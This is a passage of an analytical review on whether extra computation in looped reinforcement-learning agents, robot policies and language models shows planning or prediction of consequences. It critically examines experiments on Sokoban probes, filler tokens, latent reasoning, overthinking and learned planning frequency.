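This rules out a fixed warm-up that takes equally long on every board. But many networks, including ones with no environment to predict, take longer to settle when the input is harder. Looped Actor adapts a puzzle network from *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues, 2026). That network stops when its internal state has nearly stopped changing. It used more loops on Sudokus with more empty cells and when combining longer sequences of permutations, and was still about 98% accurate on sequences four times as long as those in training. Its computation time follows difficulty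 in much the same way even though it takes no actions.

The stopping rule could produce part of the rise in Sokoban. Suppose a loop changes the log odds of one of two actions by 0.1. If the network gave both actions equal probability, the divergence is 0.00125 and it continues. If it already gave one action 99% probability, the divergence is only 0.00005 and it stops. The same change in log odds therefore makes the network stop sooner when it already strongly favors one action. With one push left, there is often only one sensible move, while early positions offer several.

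The difference between solved and failed episodes is harder to explain this way. If the number of loops depended only on how complicated the board looked, it should rise in failed episodes too. Perhaps the network takes longer on long solutions only when it is finding them. But in failed episodes the agent may also wander through many near-identical positions until time runs out, which could hide the pattern. Comparing only the positions before the first push that makes the puzzle unsolvable would help separate the two explanations.

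### What the loops add to the plan

To find out what changes inside the network, Rusch and colleagues computed optimal solutions for 50,000 levels and trained probes to predict the pushes in those solutions. Each probe took the network's whole internal state as input and predicted which box was pushed and in which direction, out of 16 possibilities.

| Push in the optimal solution | Accuracy after 1 loop | Accuracy after 16 loops | Share of errors removed |
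|---|---|---|---|
| Next | 0.50 | 0.75 | 50% |
| Fourth | 0.30 | 0.45 | 21% |
| Sixteenth | 0.27 | 0.30 | 4% |

The probe's large improvement on the next push is weaker evidence of planning than it looks. The network has to choose a move, so if looping makes it choose better, its internal state must contain better information about what to do next. This would be true whether the network plans or only refines its reaction to the board. The probe's accuracy after one loop is also not far above the 0.42 expected from guessing at random among pushes that don't run into anything.

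A plan should show up in the pushes further ahead. The network has some information about the sixteenth push, since a probe that saw only the input scored 0.16. But nearly all of that information is present after one loop, so extra computation does little to extend the plan. In the DRC, by contrast, the chains of predicted pushes grew longer as the agent waited. Rusch and colleagues conclude that looping sharpens local decisions while the network builds a coarse long-range plan. Their results support the claim about local decisions much better than the claim about building a plan.

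However, these results don't show that the network fails to look ahead, because it recomputes everything at the next step and so only has to get the current move right. In the corridor level, it would have to detect that the obvious push blocks the second box, but it wouldn't have to work out which box moves sixteenth. The probe also tests for the order of the pushes, which the DRC's map of routes doesn't include, so even a DRC with a good plan might do badly on this test. In addition, only levels with long solutions have a sixteenth push.

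A better test would edit Looped Actor's internal state, as Bush and colleagues did with the DRC. If adding a conflict between two box routes made the agent change its next push, and perhaps loop for longer, that would connect its computation to the consequences of its actions. Rusch and colleagues report probes but no such edits.

### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

Research on looped policies tends to describe several different results as a benefit of more computation. They answer different questions:

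| Comparison | What differs | What a difference shows |
|---|---|---|
| One trained agent with extra time | Computation only | The agent could still improve its choice when it normally acts |
| Agents trained with different numbers of loops | Computation and learned weights | Training finds a better policy when more computation is available |
| One agent that sets its own stopping times | The input | Its computation settles later on some inputs than on others |

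The thinking-time test requires giving extra time to a single trained agent, but Rusch and colleagues trained separate versions of Looped Actor that always used 4, 8 or 16 loops. The 4-loop and 8-loop versions did substantially worse than the version that chooses when to stop, while the 16-loop version matched it. The self-stopping version was over 60% faster, so it saves computation without losing performance. But because the separate versions have different weights, we can't infer from their scores how the 16-loop version would perform if stopped after 4 loops, or how any of them would perform with 32.

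If Looped Actor were forced to continue after it had stopped, it might gain very little, because it stops when its action probabilities have almost stopped changing. A good stopping rule can therefore remove the gain that the thinking-time test measures, whether or not the agent plans. Stopping the agent early or shuffling its loop counts between positions would be more informative. If the agent solves fewer levels after the shuffle, with the same total number of loops, then it was using them where they helped.

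### A robot policy with very large gains

RD-VLA, a robot policy by Tur, Naghiyev and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent-Depth VLA*, comes close to the original test. It takes camera images and an instruction, and repeatedly updates an internal state before it outputs movements for a robot arm. The researchers ran one trained network for different numbers of iterations on a set of simulated tasks:

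| Iterations | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 24 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 8.4% | 40.5% | 84.1% | 92.6% | 93.0% | 93.1% | 92.1% |

The rise from 8.4% to about 93% is much larger than the 5-point gain in Sokoban, but it is much weaker evidence of planning. RD-VLA's internal state starts as random noise, and in training the network ran for a random number of iterations, typically around 32. After one iteration, it has barely begun to replace the noise with anything useful. Most of the rise therefore comes from giving the network enough iterations to settle, and the curve is almost flat beyond eight.

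RD-VLA can also stop by itself when its proposed movements change by less than a threshold. In one example, it used 7 to 9 iterations for moving and placing an object, and about 14 for grasping. Tur and colleagues take this to mean that it thinks longer about more complex actions. But grasping needs precision and may not need foresight, so the network could show this pattern without predicting anything.

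In a rough comparison based on their figures, stopping when the movements settled was no better than giving every decision the same number of iterations, and at about 4 iterations it was worse. With the plain stopping rule, an average of 7.66 iterations gave 91.4% success, while a fixed 8 gave 92.6%. An average of 4.30 gave 78.9%, while a fixed 4 gave 84.1%. At least in this policy, the decisions that take longest to settle are not reliably the ones that benefit most from more time.

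### Training with more computation

Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies that run one small recurrent block for a fixed number of steps per action. On some box-moving and robot tasks, success was up to ten times as high with ten steps as with one. On a version of Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a switch also flips its neighbors, the ten-step policy solved 72% of training tasks, while a deep network without repetition solved almost none.

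These policies might have done better because they collected better experience during training. To test this, the researchers trained a second network only on the moves that another agent had made. The largest improvement came when the second network used five steps, even though the agent that collected the data used one. So the benefit comes mainly from what a network can compute from its experience, which could be a prediction of consequences or any other function too complicated for a single step.

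Anokhin and colleagues, whose two-layer Sokoban agent caught up with a four-layer one as it moved, also compared networks that keep their internal state between time steps with networks that reset it. All of the networks in this table did about the same amount of computation per step, with deeper ones made narrower to compensate:

| Layers | Levels solved, state kept | Levels solved, state reset |
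|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.2% | 4.6% |
| 2 | 98.5% | 52.9% |
| 4 | 98.7% | 78.5% |
| 8 | 95.7% | 92.0% |
| 16 | 88.6% | 93.0% |

A one-layer network performs very well if it keeps its state between steps, but is nearly useless if its state is reset at every step. Computation spread over several moves can evidently replace layers within a move. But a single layer with small convolutions can pass detailed information only one square across the board at a time, so the gain doesn't show that the network uses the extra steps to predict anything. The network that keeps its state does worse with 16 layers than with four, possibly because such deep recurrent networks are harder to train.

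The results also suggest caution in interpreting Looped Actor's stopping times. Looped Actor has to repeat its whole computation before every move, while a network with memory could do most of its planning early and then act on the plan almost immediately. Such a network might plan far ahead even if its computation time at any one step had little relation to the number of pushes remaining.

### Spending time where it is worth most

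The number of remaining pushes is only a stand-in for how much an agent needs more time. Ghugare and colleagues propose a more direct measure, the value of compute. Let v_5(s) be the reward that a five-step policy can expect from state s. If a one-step policy takes over for n moves, collects reward R_n (discounted for delay) and leaves the agent in state s_n, the value of compute is

v_5(s) − [R_n + γⁿ v_5(s_n)]

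The measure is the reward the agent loses by thinking less for n moves. In a task with four boxes, the loss was greatest in the first half of an episode and fell towards zero as the boxes reached their targets. The two policies have different weights, so the measure mixes the effect of thinking time with the effect of training. Applying it to one network with different numbers of loops would show whether Looped Actor loops most where looping increases reward most.

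When thinking uses up time in the environment, an agent can learn from reward how long to think. In *Finding the Time to Think*, Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) combined a tree search with a small network, the gate, that sets how long the search runs. The game continues during the search, controlled by a fast policy. In Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake, the gate could set the search to last one to four frames, with the same amount of search per frame. It beat the best fixed search length by 10% in Pac-Man, 65% in Tetris and 11% in Snake. Unlike in RD-VLA, choosing when to spend time on search clearly mattered in these games.

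This agent certainly plans, because its designers gave it a search and an exact simulator of the game, but it doesn't always search longest in the most dangerous positions. In Tetris, it searches longer when the board is crowded. In Pac-Man, it searches longest when the ghosts are far away and reacts quickly when one is near, since a late plan is useless. The time an agent takes depends on how much a delay would hurt as well as on how hard the decision is, so even a perfect planner need not spend more time on harder positions.

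The gate also makes its decision without searching. Its inputs are the game and the planner's assessment of the position, and training adjusts it according to the rewards that follow. Muppidi and colleagues note that the same method would work with any procedure that improves an action when it runs for longer. The gate doesn't require that procedure to use a model. Similarly, an agent in Hanna and Corrado's corridor can learn when to stop thinking without predicting what its actions will do.

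### Why a proof that computation helps does not show a model

Ghugare and colleagues prove that some tasks require a lot of computation per action. Let t(n) be a time limit for inputs of n bits, and let g(n) be a much tighter one that grows more slowly than t(n)/log t(n). Then there is a task for which some policy running in time proportional to t(n) is optimal, while every policy limited to g(n) does arbitrarily worse. (The policies must also have programs below some fixed length.)

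The proof constructs a task in which each state contains a program's code, followed by padding, and the agent must answer 0 or 1. The correct answer is the opposite of what that program would output if it received the same state, provided it finishes within the limit. A fast policy cannot always answer correctly, because some states contain its own code, and whatever it outputs there, the correct answer is the opposite. A slower policy can answer correctly by running the program and giving the opposite of its output.

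Every episode in this task ends after one action, so the agent has no later state to predict and no use for knowledge of how actions change the environment. The slower policy simulates a program written in its input rather than the consequences of its possible actions. The theorem therefore shows that more computation can be necessary even when an internal model, in the sense used here, has no role.

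Rusch and colleagues adapt the construction to show that varying the computation can help too. They add one bit to the state that marks it as easy or hard. On an easy state the correct answer is always 0, which takes at most cn steps for some constant c. A hard state can take up to q(n) steps, but appears with a probability of only 1/q(n). A policy that stops early on easy states therefore needs on average at most

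(1 − 1/q(n)) × cn + (1/q(n)) × q(n) ≤ cn + 1

steps. An optimal policy that takes equally long on all states of the same length needs more than n² steps on each of them once n is large enough. With c = 10 and n = 1,000, for instance, that would be about 10,000 steps compared with more than a million. The policy that varies its time saves computation by stopping early on the easy states, which are by far the most common. These episodes also end after a single action, so again there is no later state to predict.

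## Extra reasoning in language models

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Each token passes through a fixed stack of layers, which limits how much the model can work out before it writes the next one. There are four main ways to give it more computation, and each can improve its answers without predicting what any action will do:

| Extra computation | What the model does | How it could help without predicting consequences |
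|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Writes text before its answer | The text stores partial results, or prompts a behavior the model already has |
| Repeated sampling | Answers several times, and a checker or a vote picks one answer | More tries give more chances to be right |
| Filler tokens | Reads or writes dots or numbers between the question and the answer | The extra positions give it more room to look up and combine facts |
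| Hidden-state updates | Runs the same layers again before it writes | Its answer has more time to settle |

### Repeated sampling

Suppose a model solves a problem in 20% of independent tries, and a checker recognizes a correct answer. The chance that at least one of five tries succeeds is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%

With ten tries, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89%. This gain involves no planning, because no single try is better than before and a program that guessed at random with the same success rate would gain just as much.

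In practice, the gain from repeated tries is often smaller, because a model tends to fail on the same problems each time. If a model solves half the problems 40% of the time and never solves the other half, its average is still 20%. But five tries at each problem then solve only 46% of them, and no number of tries can solve more than half.

Without a checker, one can sample several answers from the model and choose the most common. This helps only if the right answer is the most common one. If the model gives the right answer 20% of the time and the same wrong answer 30% of the time, taking more samples makes a wrong result more likely.

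A checker can also turn the whole system into a planner. If a language model proposes several lists of Sokoban moves and a simulator plays each one out, the two together are searching. But the simulator supplies the model of the game, so the gain doesn't show whether the language model has its own.

### Thinking as a choice among known behaviors

Hanna and Corrado's concept of thought actions, which change an agent's internal state but not its environment, also applies to written reasoning. Here, the thought state is the text that doesn't count towards the final answer, and writing more of it is a thought action.

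They prove that if one round of policy improvement makes an agent take several thought actions in a row, each one must lead to a thought state where the expected reward is higher under its existing policy. Decision-time planning also improves the agent's choice in its current situation, so thought actions and planning can look the same from outside, even though thought actions don't require prediction.

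Hanna and Corrado show how this can work in a 5×5 grid. The agent can move or output a letter (A, B or C), which has no effect on the grid. They first trained it to imitate another agent that walked to the lower right corner after an A and to the upper left corner after a B. Next, they rewarded it only for visiting the lower right corner and then the upper left, a task it had never seen.

The agent learned much faster when it could output letters. It learned to output A, walk to the lower right, output B and walk to the upper left. The letters triggered two behaviors it already had from earlier training, in the right order, but didn't help it predict where its moves would lead. Agents without the earlier training never learned the task, with or without letters. A language model has learned many behaviors from its training text, so a sentence such as "let me check each case" could help in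 the same way.

Their test on language models is less convincing evidence about thinking time. When they asked 11 models to add five four-digit numbers, accuracy was between 0% and 7%. It was between 29% and 96% in the "thinking" condition, but there the researchers had written the correct partial sums into the prompt, which left the model only two numbers to add. This shows that the models do better from a good thought state, as the theory requires, but not that they would reach that state by themselves. The partial sums also gave them information that a thinking step would not.

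### Whether the written steps matter

If a model gains because its written reasoning predicts consequences, replacing that reasoning with irrelevant text should remove the gain. Valmeekam and Palod (2025) tested something close to this in *Beyond Semantics*. They trained small transformers from scratch on a formal solver's reasoning steps followed by its solutions. Other models, trained on steps unrelated to the problem, performed about as well, and better on unfamiliar types of task. The models trained on correct steps sometimes reached a correct solution through invalid steps.

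Harder problems give a different result. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports a similar experiment on grade-school mathematics, with reasoning steps swapped between problems. As problems needed more operations, the accuracy of the model trained on swapped steps fell sharply compared with models trained on correct steps. So the content of the steps does matter when a problem needs many operations. Even then, the steps may only store partial results, as in a long sum.

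### Filler tokens

Filler tokens give a model more computation without adding reasoning to the text. In 2023, replacing a model's written reasoning with dots gave no benefit, and in 2024 small transformers learned to use dots only with special training. Ryan Greenblatt found that several later, larger commercial models benefit without such training. For example, 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions that chain three facts together from 18% to 34%.

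Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found the same in two models with public weights, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One of their tasks was to solve a chain of equations, such as finding 3da − 79 given that ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21 (the answer is 164). Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on this task from 31% to 61%, and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%.

The gain disappeared when the filler came before the question, so a general warm-up can't explain it. Filler placed there adds computation, but that computation can't depend on the question, because each position in these models can only use information from earlier positions. This resembles the control suggested earlier for Sokoban, in which the agent warms up on a different board.

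The researchers also looked at what the model computes during the filler. When DeepSeek V3 had to recall and add two numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, the researchers could read one number from its activations at the early dots and the other at later dots. The sum appeared just before the answer. When the model answered incorrectly, both numbers were usually present but the sum was missing.

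To test whether the model uses this information, researchers paired questions that added the same number to different facts, then copied the stored activations at the dots from the first question to the second. When the model answered the second question, the first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th in its ranking of possible next tokens. In 13% of pairs, the model gave the first question's answer. The model therefore uses information carried by the dots, though the second question still strongly influences its answer.

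Adding more dots doesn't let the model reason through a longer chain of dependent steps. Information can pass from one position to the next only by moving up a layer, so the number of layers limits the length of the chain. Written reasoning avoids this limit because each new word is fed back in at the first layer. Consistent with this, Brauer and colleagues found that the computation during filler looked like the model's ordinary single pass spread over more positions, rather than like written steps. A gain from filler is therefore poor evidence that a model is looking further ahead.

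Some effects of filler are not due to hidden computation. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a model with about 91% accuracy on multiplication improved by 1.5% with Fibonacci numbers as filler, but its accuracy dropped almost to zero with the names of animals or fruits. Some fillers evidently change what kind of text the model predicts should come next.

### A model that changes its answer

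Other models do their extra computation by updating a hidden state. Huginn, a language model with 3.5 billion weights, has two layers that read the text, four that it can repeat any number of times, and two that turn the result into a prediction. Training varied the number of repetitions at random, so researchers can stop the model after any repetition and read its current answer.

Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, did this for 30 repetitions on 260 multiple-choice questions, and ran each question 25 times with its four answers in random order. One question points out that starfish aren't fish and asks how they are classified. The model first leaned towards "fish" and then changed to "echinoderm".

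A case counted as backtracking if one answer led for at least three repetitions, a different answer later led for at least three, and the model ended on the second answer. This happened in 32% of cases. In 72% of these backtracking cases, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, and in 52% of them the new answer was correct.

Cases with backtracking had 34% higher accuracy than the rest, and Cui and Ye conclude that revising makes the model more accurate. But this is a correlation across different cases, and the questions on which the model changes its answer may differ from the rest in other ways. A better comparison would score the model's answers just before and just after each change. Their breakdown of abandoned answers can't be used for this because it covers only the three wrong options, which together make up 100%, so it doesn't show how often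 the model abandoned a right answer. If they left out cases where it did, the chance rate for the closest wrong option is 33%, not the 25% they use.

The model also took longer on harder questions. It kept changing its predictions for 54% more repetitions when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated. (The abstract says that easier options shorten this phase by 54%, but the same difference measured from the harder options is a reduction of only 35%.) When no option was correct, it stayed uncertain throughout.

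Cui and Ye call this process search. Yet many networks take longer to settle on harder inputs, including puzzle networks that never act. The model can also change its answer without rejecting anything, if evidence for "fish" builds up faster than evidence for "echinoderm". Multiple-choice questions also involve no actions whose consequences the model could predict. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) had looked for step-by-step reasoning in the same model on arithmetic and found little evidence of it, though its methods could have missed some.

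### Hidden steps that a model doesn't need

Coconut trains a model to reason without words by feeding its last hidden state back in as its next input. Its inventors reported that the model uses these hidden states to explore a graph much as breadth-first search does. The test questions give a list of statements such as "every dax is a wug" and ask which of two categories something belongs to. Each statement is a link in a graph, and the answer is whichever category the links lead to.

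Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, found the same search-like pattern in a model that received fixed extra tokens instead of its own hidden states. They then removed the thoughts from a trained Coconut model. Its accuracy on arithmetic fell from 35.7% to 7.7%, but on the graph questions, where the search-like pattern appeared, it fell only from 98.0% to 97.8%, so the model didn't need its thoughts for that task.

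In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) found that four existing language models fine-tuned with this method lost at most one percentage point on the graph questions without their thoughts. These models seem to find the answer in a single pass and then carry it through the hidden steps. But a small two-layer model trained from scratch dropped from 94.5% to 13.8% without its thoughts, so some models learn to depend on them.

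### Swapping links at a known distance

Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal*, designed a test that can tell whether hidden steps follow a graph link by link. They trained five versions of the same four-layer transformer from scratch:

- **Direct** answers immediately.
- **Chain-of-thought** writes out the links before it answers.
- **Pause-token** gets six identical extra tokens.
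- **Full-latent** makes six hidden steps and can still see the question when it answers.
- **Bottleneck-latent** also makes six hidden steps, but can use only the hidden states from those steps when it answers.

The researchers trained all the models on questions whose solutions were three to six links long, and most did well at those lengths. On questions with seven to twelve links, the two latent versions did best and the chain-of-thought model did worst, even though it was trained on correct written proofs.

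The other three versions had learned shortcuts that let them score well without following the whole path. In the training graphs, the right answer tended to have fewer links pointing to it than the wrong one. When Cheng and Zhang reversed this pattern without changing the right answer, the accuracy of the direct and pause-token versions changed a lot. The chain-of-thought version relied on a similar clue when choosing its first link.

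To test the latent versions, the researchers swapped two links at a chosen distance from the start. In this simplified example, the question asks where `r` leads:

```
Original             Links swapped at distance 3
r -> a -> b -> A     r -> a -> b -> B
s -> c -> d -> B     s -> c -> d -> A
```

The swap changes the answer from A to B. It doesn't change anything within two links of `r` or the number of links at any point, so a shortcut based on counting links can't detect the swap.

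They ran the model on both graphs, copied its hidden state after step t from the swapped run into the original run, and let it continue. If the model follows links outward from `r`, an early hidden state shouldn't contain anything about a distant swap, so copying it should have no effect. A later state should contain the new path and change the answer. A nearby swap should take effect at earlier steps than a distant one.

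This pattern was clear in bottleneck-latent, less clear in full-latent and absent in pause-token. For a swap at distance four in eight-link questions, copying the state at the most effective step made the model choose the swapped answer in about 70% more cases. Cheng and Zhang also found that eight of the 20 components that update the hidden states were enough to reproduce most of the effect.

This is much better evidence of step-by-step look-ahead than a performance gain is, because look-ahead predicts when a particular fact should start to matter. If a network only needed to settle, there would be no reason to expect it to respond to nearby links before distant ones. The same is true of a network that used a shortcut, since the swap leaves the shortcut unchanged.

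A thinking-time test would probably have missed that Bottleneck-latent follows the links, because it performed about the same with five, six or seven hidden steps. It can follow more than one link per step, so six steps may already be enough. The accuracy of Pause-token, which didn't follow the links, changed when the researchers added a seventh step.

The question gives the model the graph, and following a link doesn't change anything, so the experiment shows look-ahead along given connections without a learned model of what actions do. The networks are also very small, the task is artificial, and the bottleneck forces the answer to depend on the hidden steps. But the same design could work for an agent. In Sokoban, researchers could place a wall at different distances along a box's route and check at which thinking step the wall starts to affect the first push.

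### When longer reasoning hurts

More reasoning doesn't always improve a language model's answers. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, controlled how long models reasoned about competition mathematics. They added the word "Wait" when a model tried to finish early and cut it off when it reached the limit. This is close to the forced pause in Sokoban. For a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion weights, accuracy changed like this:

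| Tokens of reasoning | 500 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 28.2% | 37.8% | 46.5% | 53.8% | 55.8% | 54.9% |

The plateau is clear, but the fall at the end is less than one problem out of 60. Zhou and colleagues also count how often answers changed from right to wrong, but those counts imply a much larger fall than the accuracy figures show, so they add little evidence.

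Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, stopped models after each step of their written reasoning and asked for an answer. Models often reached the right answer early and then changed to a wrong one. On MathVista, a collection of mathematics questions with images, one model answered 73.0% of questions correctly after its full reasoning. It would have scored 84.9% if it had stopped on each question as soon as it had the right answer.

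Nobody can stop a model this way in practice, because it requires knowing the answer. The method is also like repeated sampling with a perfect checker, since every stopping point gives the model another try, so some of the 12-point difference may be luck. Caldarella and colleagues argue against this, noting that models lost right answers more often on open questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), where lucky guesses are easier. Luck is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

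Results for agents also vary by model. In *CLASHarness* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, raising the reasoning effort from low to high helped five of ten models and made no clear difference to four. The score of the tenth, Gemini 3.5 Flash, fell from 13.5% to 3.0% because it got stuck in loops and used up its 20 allowed steps. *TuringSpace* (2026), which uses interactive puzzles, also found that more effort helped only some models. The stronger models generally thought less, but spent a larger share of their thinking on the hard tasks.

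An average gain can also hide losses. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) reports that agents at higher effort often fail tasks they solved at lower effort, even when they solve more tasks overall. The Sokoban agent likewise failed some levels with a pause that it solved without one. But an effort setting can change how an agent approaches a task as well as how long it thinks, so comparing effort settings doesn't isolate the effect of thinking time.

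The effect is especially uneven in robots that use a model to choose their next subtask. In *DIRECT*, Dao, Ganai and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of the model Qwen3-VL 8B. The version trained to reason scored 48%, compared with 32% for the one that answered directly, but it took about two minutes per plan instead of two seconds. The direct version did at least as well on 44% of tasks. The two versions have different weights, so the gap in their scores also reflects different training. For Gemini-ER 1.6, more thinking made planning three times slower and left the score unchanged at about 63%.

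### How often an agent should plan

Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Plan*, varied how often an agent writes a plan. One of their environments is Crafter, a survival game inspired by Minecraft, which describes the agent's surroundings in words. The agent can write a plan before it acts, and the plan stays in view until it writes a new one. They tested Llama-3.3-70B without further training:

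| When the agent plans | Reward | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Every four steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |

Compared with never planning, planning every four steps raised the reward by about 10% but took 20 times as many tokens. Planning at every step took nearly 70 times as many tokens and removed most of the gain. In a second environment, where the agent explores a graph it can only partly see, the agent that planned at every step went back to places it had just left more often than any other agent. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that this happens because it keeps changing its plan.

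The best planning frequency depends on the model. In the graph environment, Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse when it planned often than when it planned once at the start or never. The researchers think the task was too simple for that model to need frequent plans.

They also trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, to decide when to plan. It first imitated examples that included plans, then learned from reward. It scored 0.387 using only 1,714 tokens, compared with 0.298 for a similarly trained agent that never planned. A model that learned to plan from reward alone scored 0.210, below the 0.274 of an agent that learned from reward without planning. This fits Hanna and Corrado's account, in which thinking is worth learning only if the policy already contains something useful that thinking can bring out.

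The gain doesn't show that the agent predicts the results of its actions. A plan such as "collect wood, then make a table" could come from text about Minecraft that the model saw in training. The plan could also help just by reminding the agent what it was doing, since it sees only its last 16 observations. When the researchers also trained the model to predict the game's next observations, its score fell. Learning to predict the environment evidently wasn't what made the plans useful, although the extra training also made the model forget more of what it knew.

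### Plans in text and computation in hidden states

A written plan is easier to examine than a hidden one. Researchers have to train probes to find a plan in a Sokoban agent, then edit its activations to see whether the plan affects its actions. With a language model, they can read the written plan, replace it and watch what the agent does.

Paglieri and colleagues gave the trained agent plans written by a person. With these plans, it collected diamonds and so completed Crafter, which it never did alone. So a written plan can steer its behavior. But when they penalized the agent during training for writing plans, it wrote fewer plans and scored about the same. It may have learned to do the same planning in its hidden states, or it may have learned reactions that made planning unnecessary, and we can't tell which from its text.

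A readable plan also may not come from the reasoning written beside it. In *SokoBench*, Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models of the time did steadily worse on simplified Sokoban puzzles once the solution needed more than 25 moves. The written solution shows where a model goes wrong, but not whether it predicted the result of each move or wrote down what a solution usually looks like.

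Editing the predictions in the text would be a better test. Suppose a model playing the corridor level writes that pushing the first box right will block the second, and then decides to push the first box up. Researchers could change the prediction to say that pushing right leaves the second box free, and let the model continue from there. If it then pushes the box right, the written prediction guided its choice. If it still pushes the box up, it either detected the error or had made its choice in its hidden states, and only tests on its activations could distinguish these explanations.
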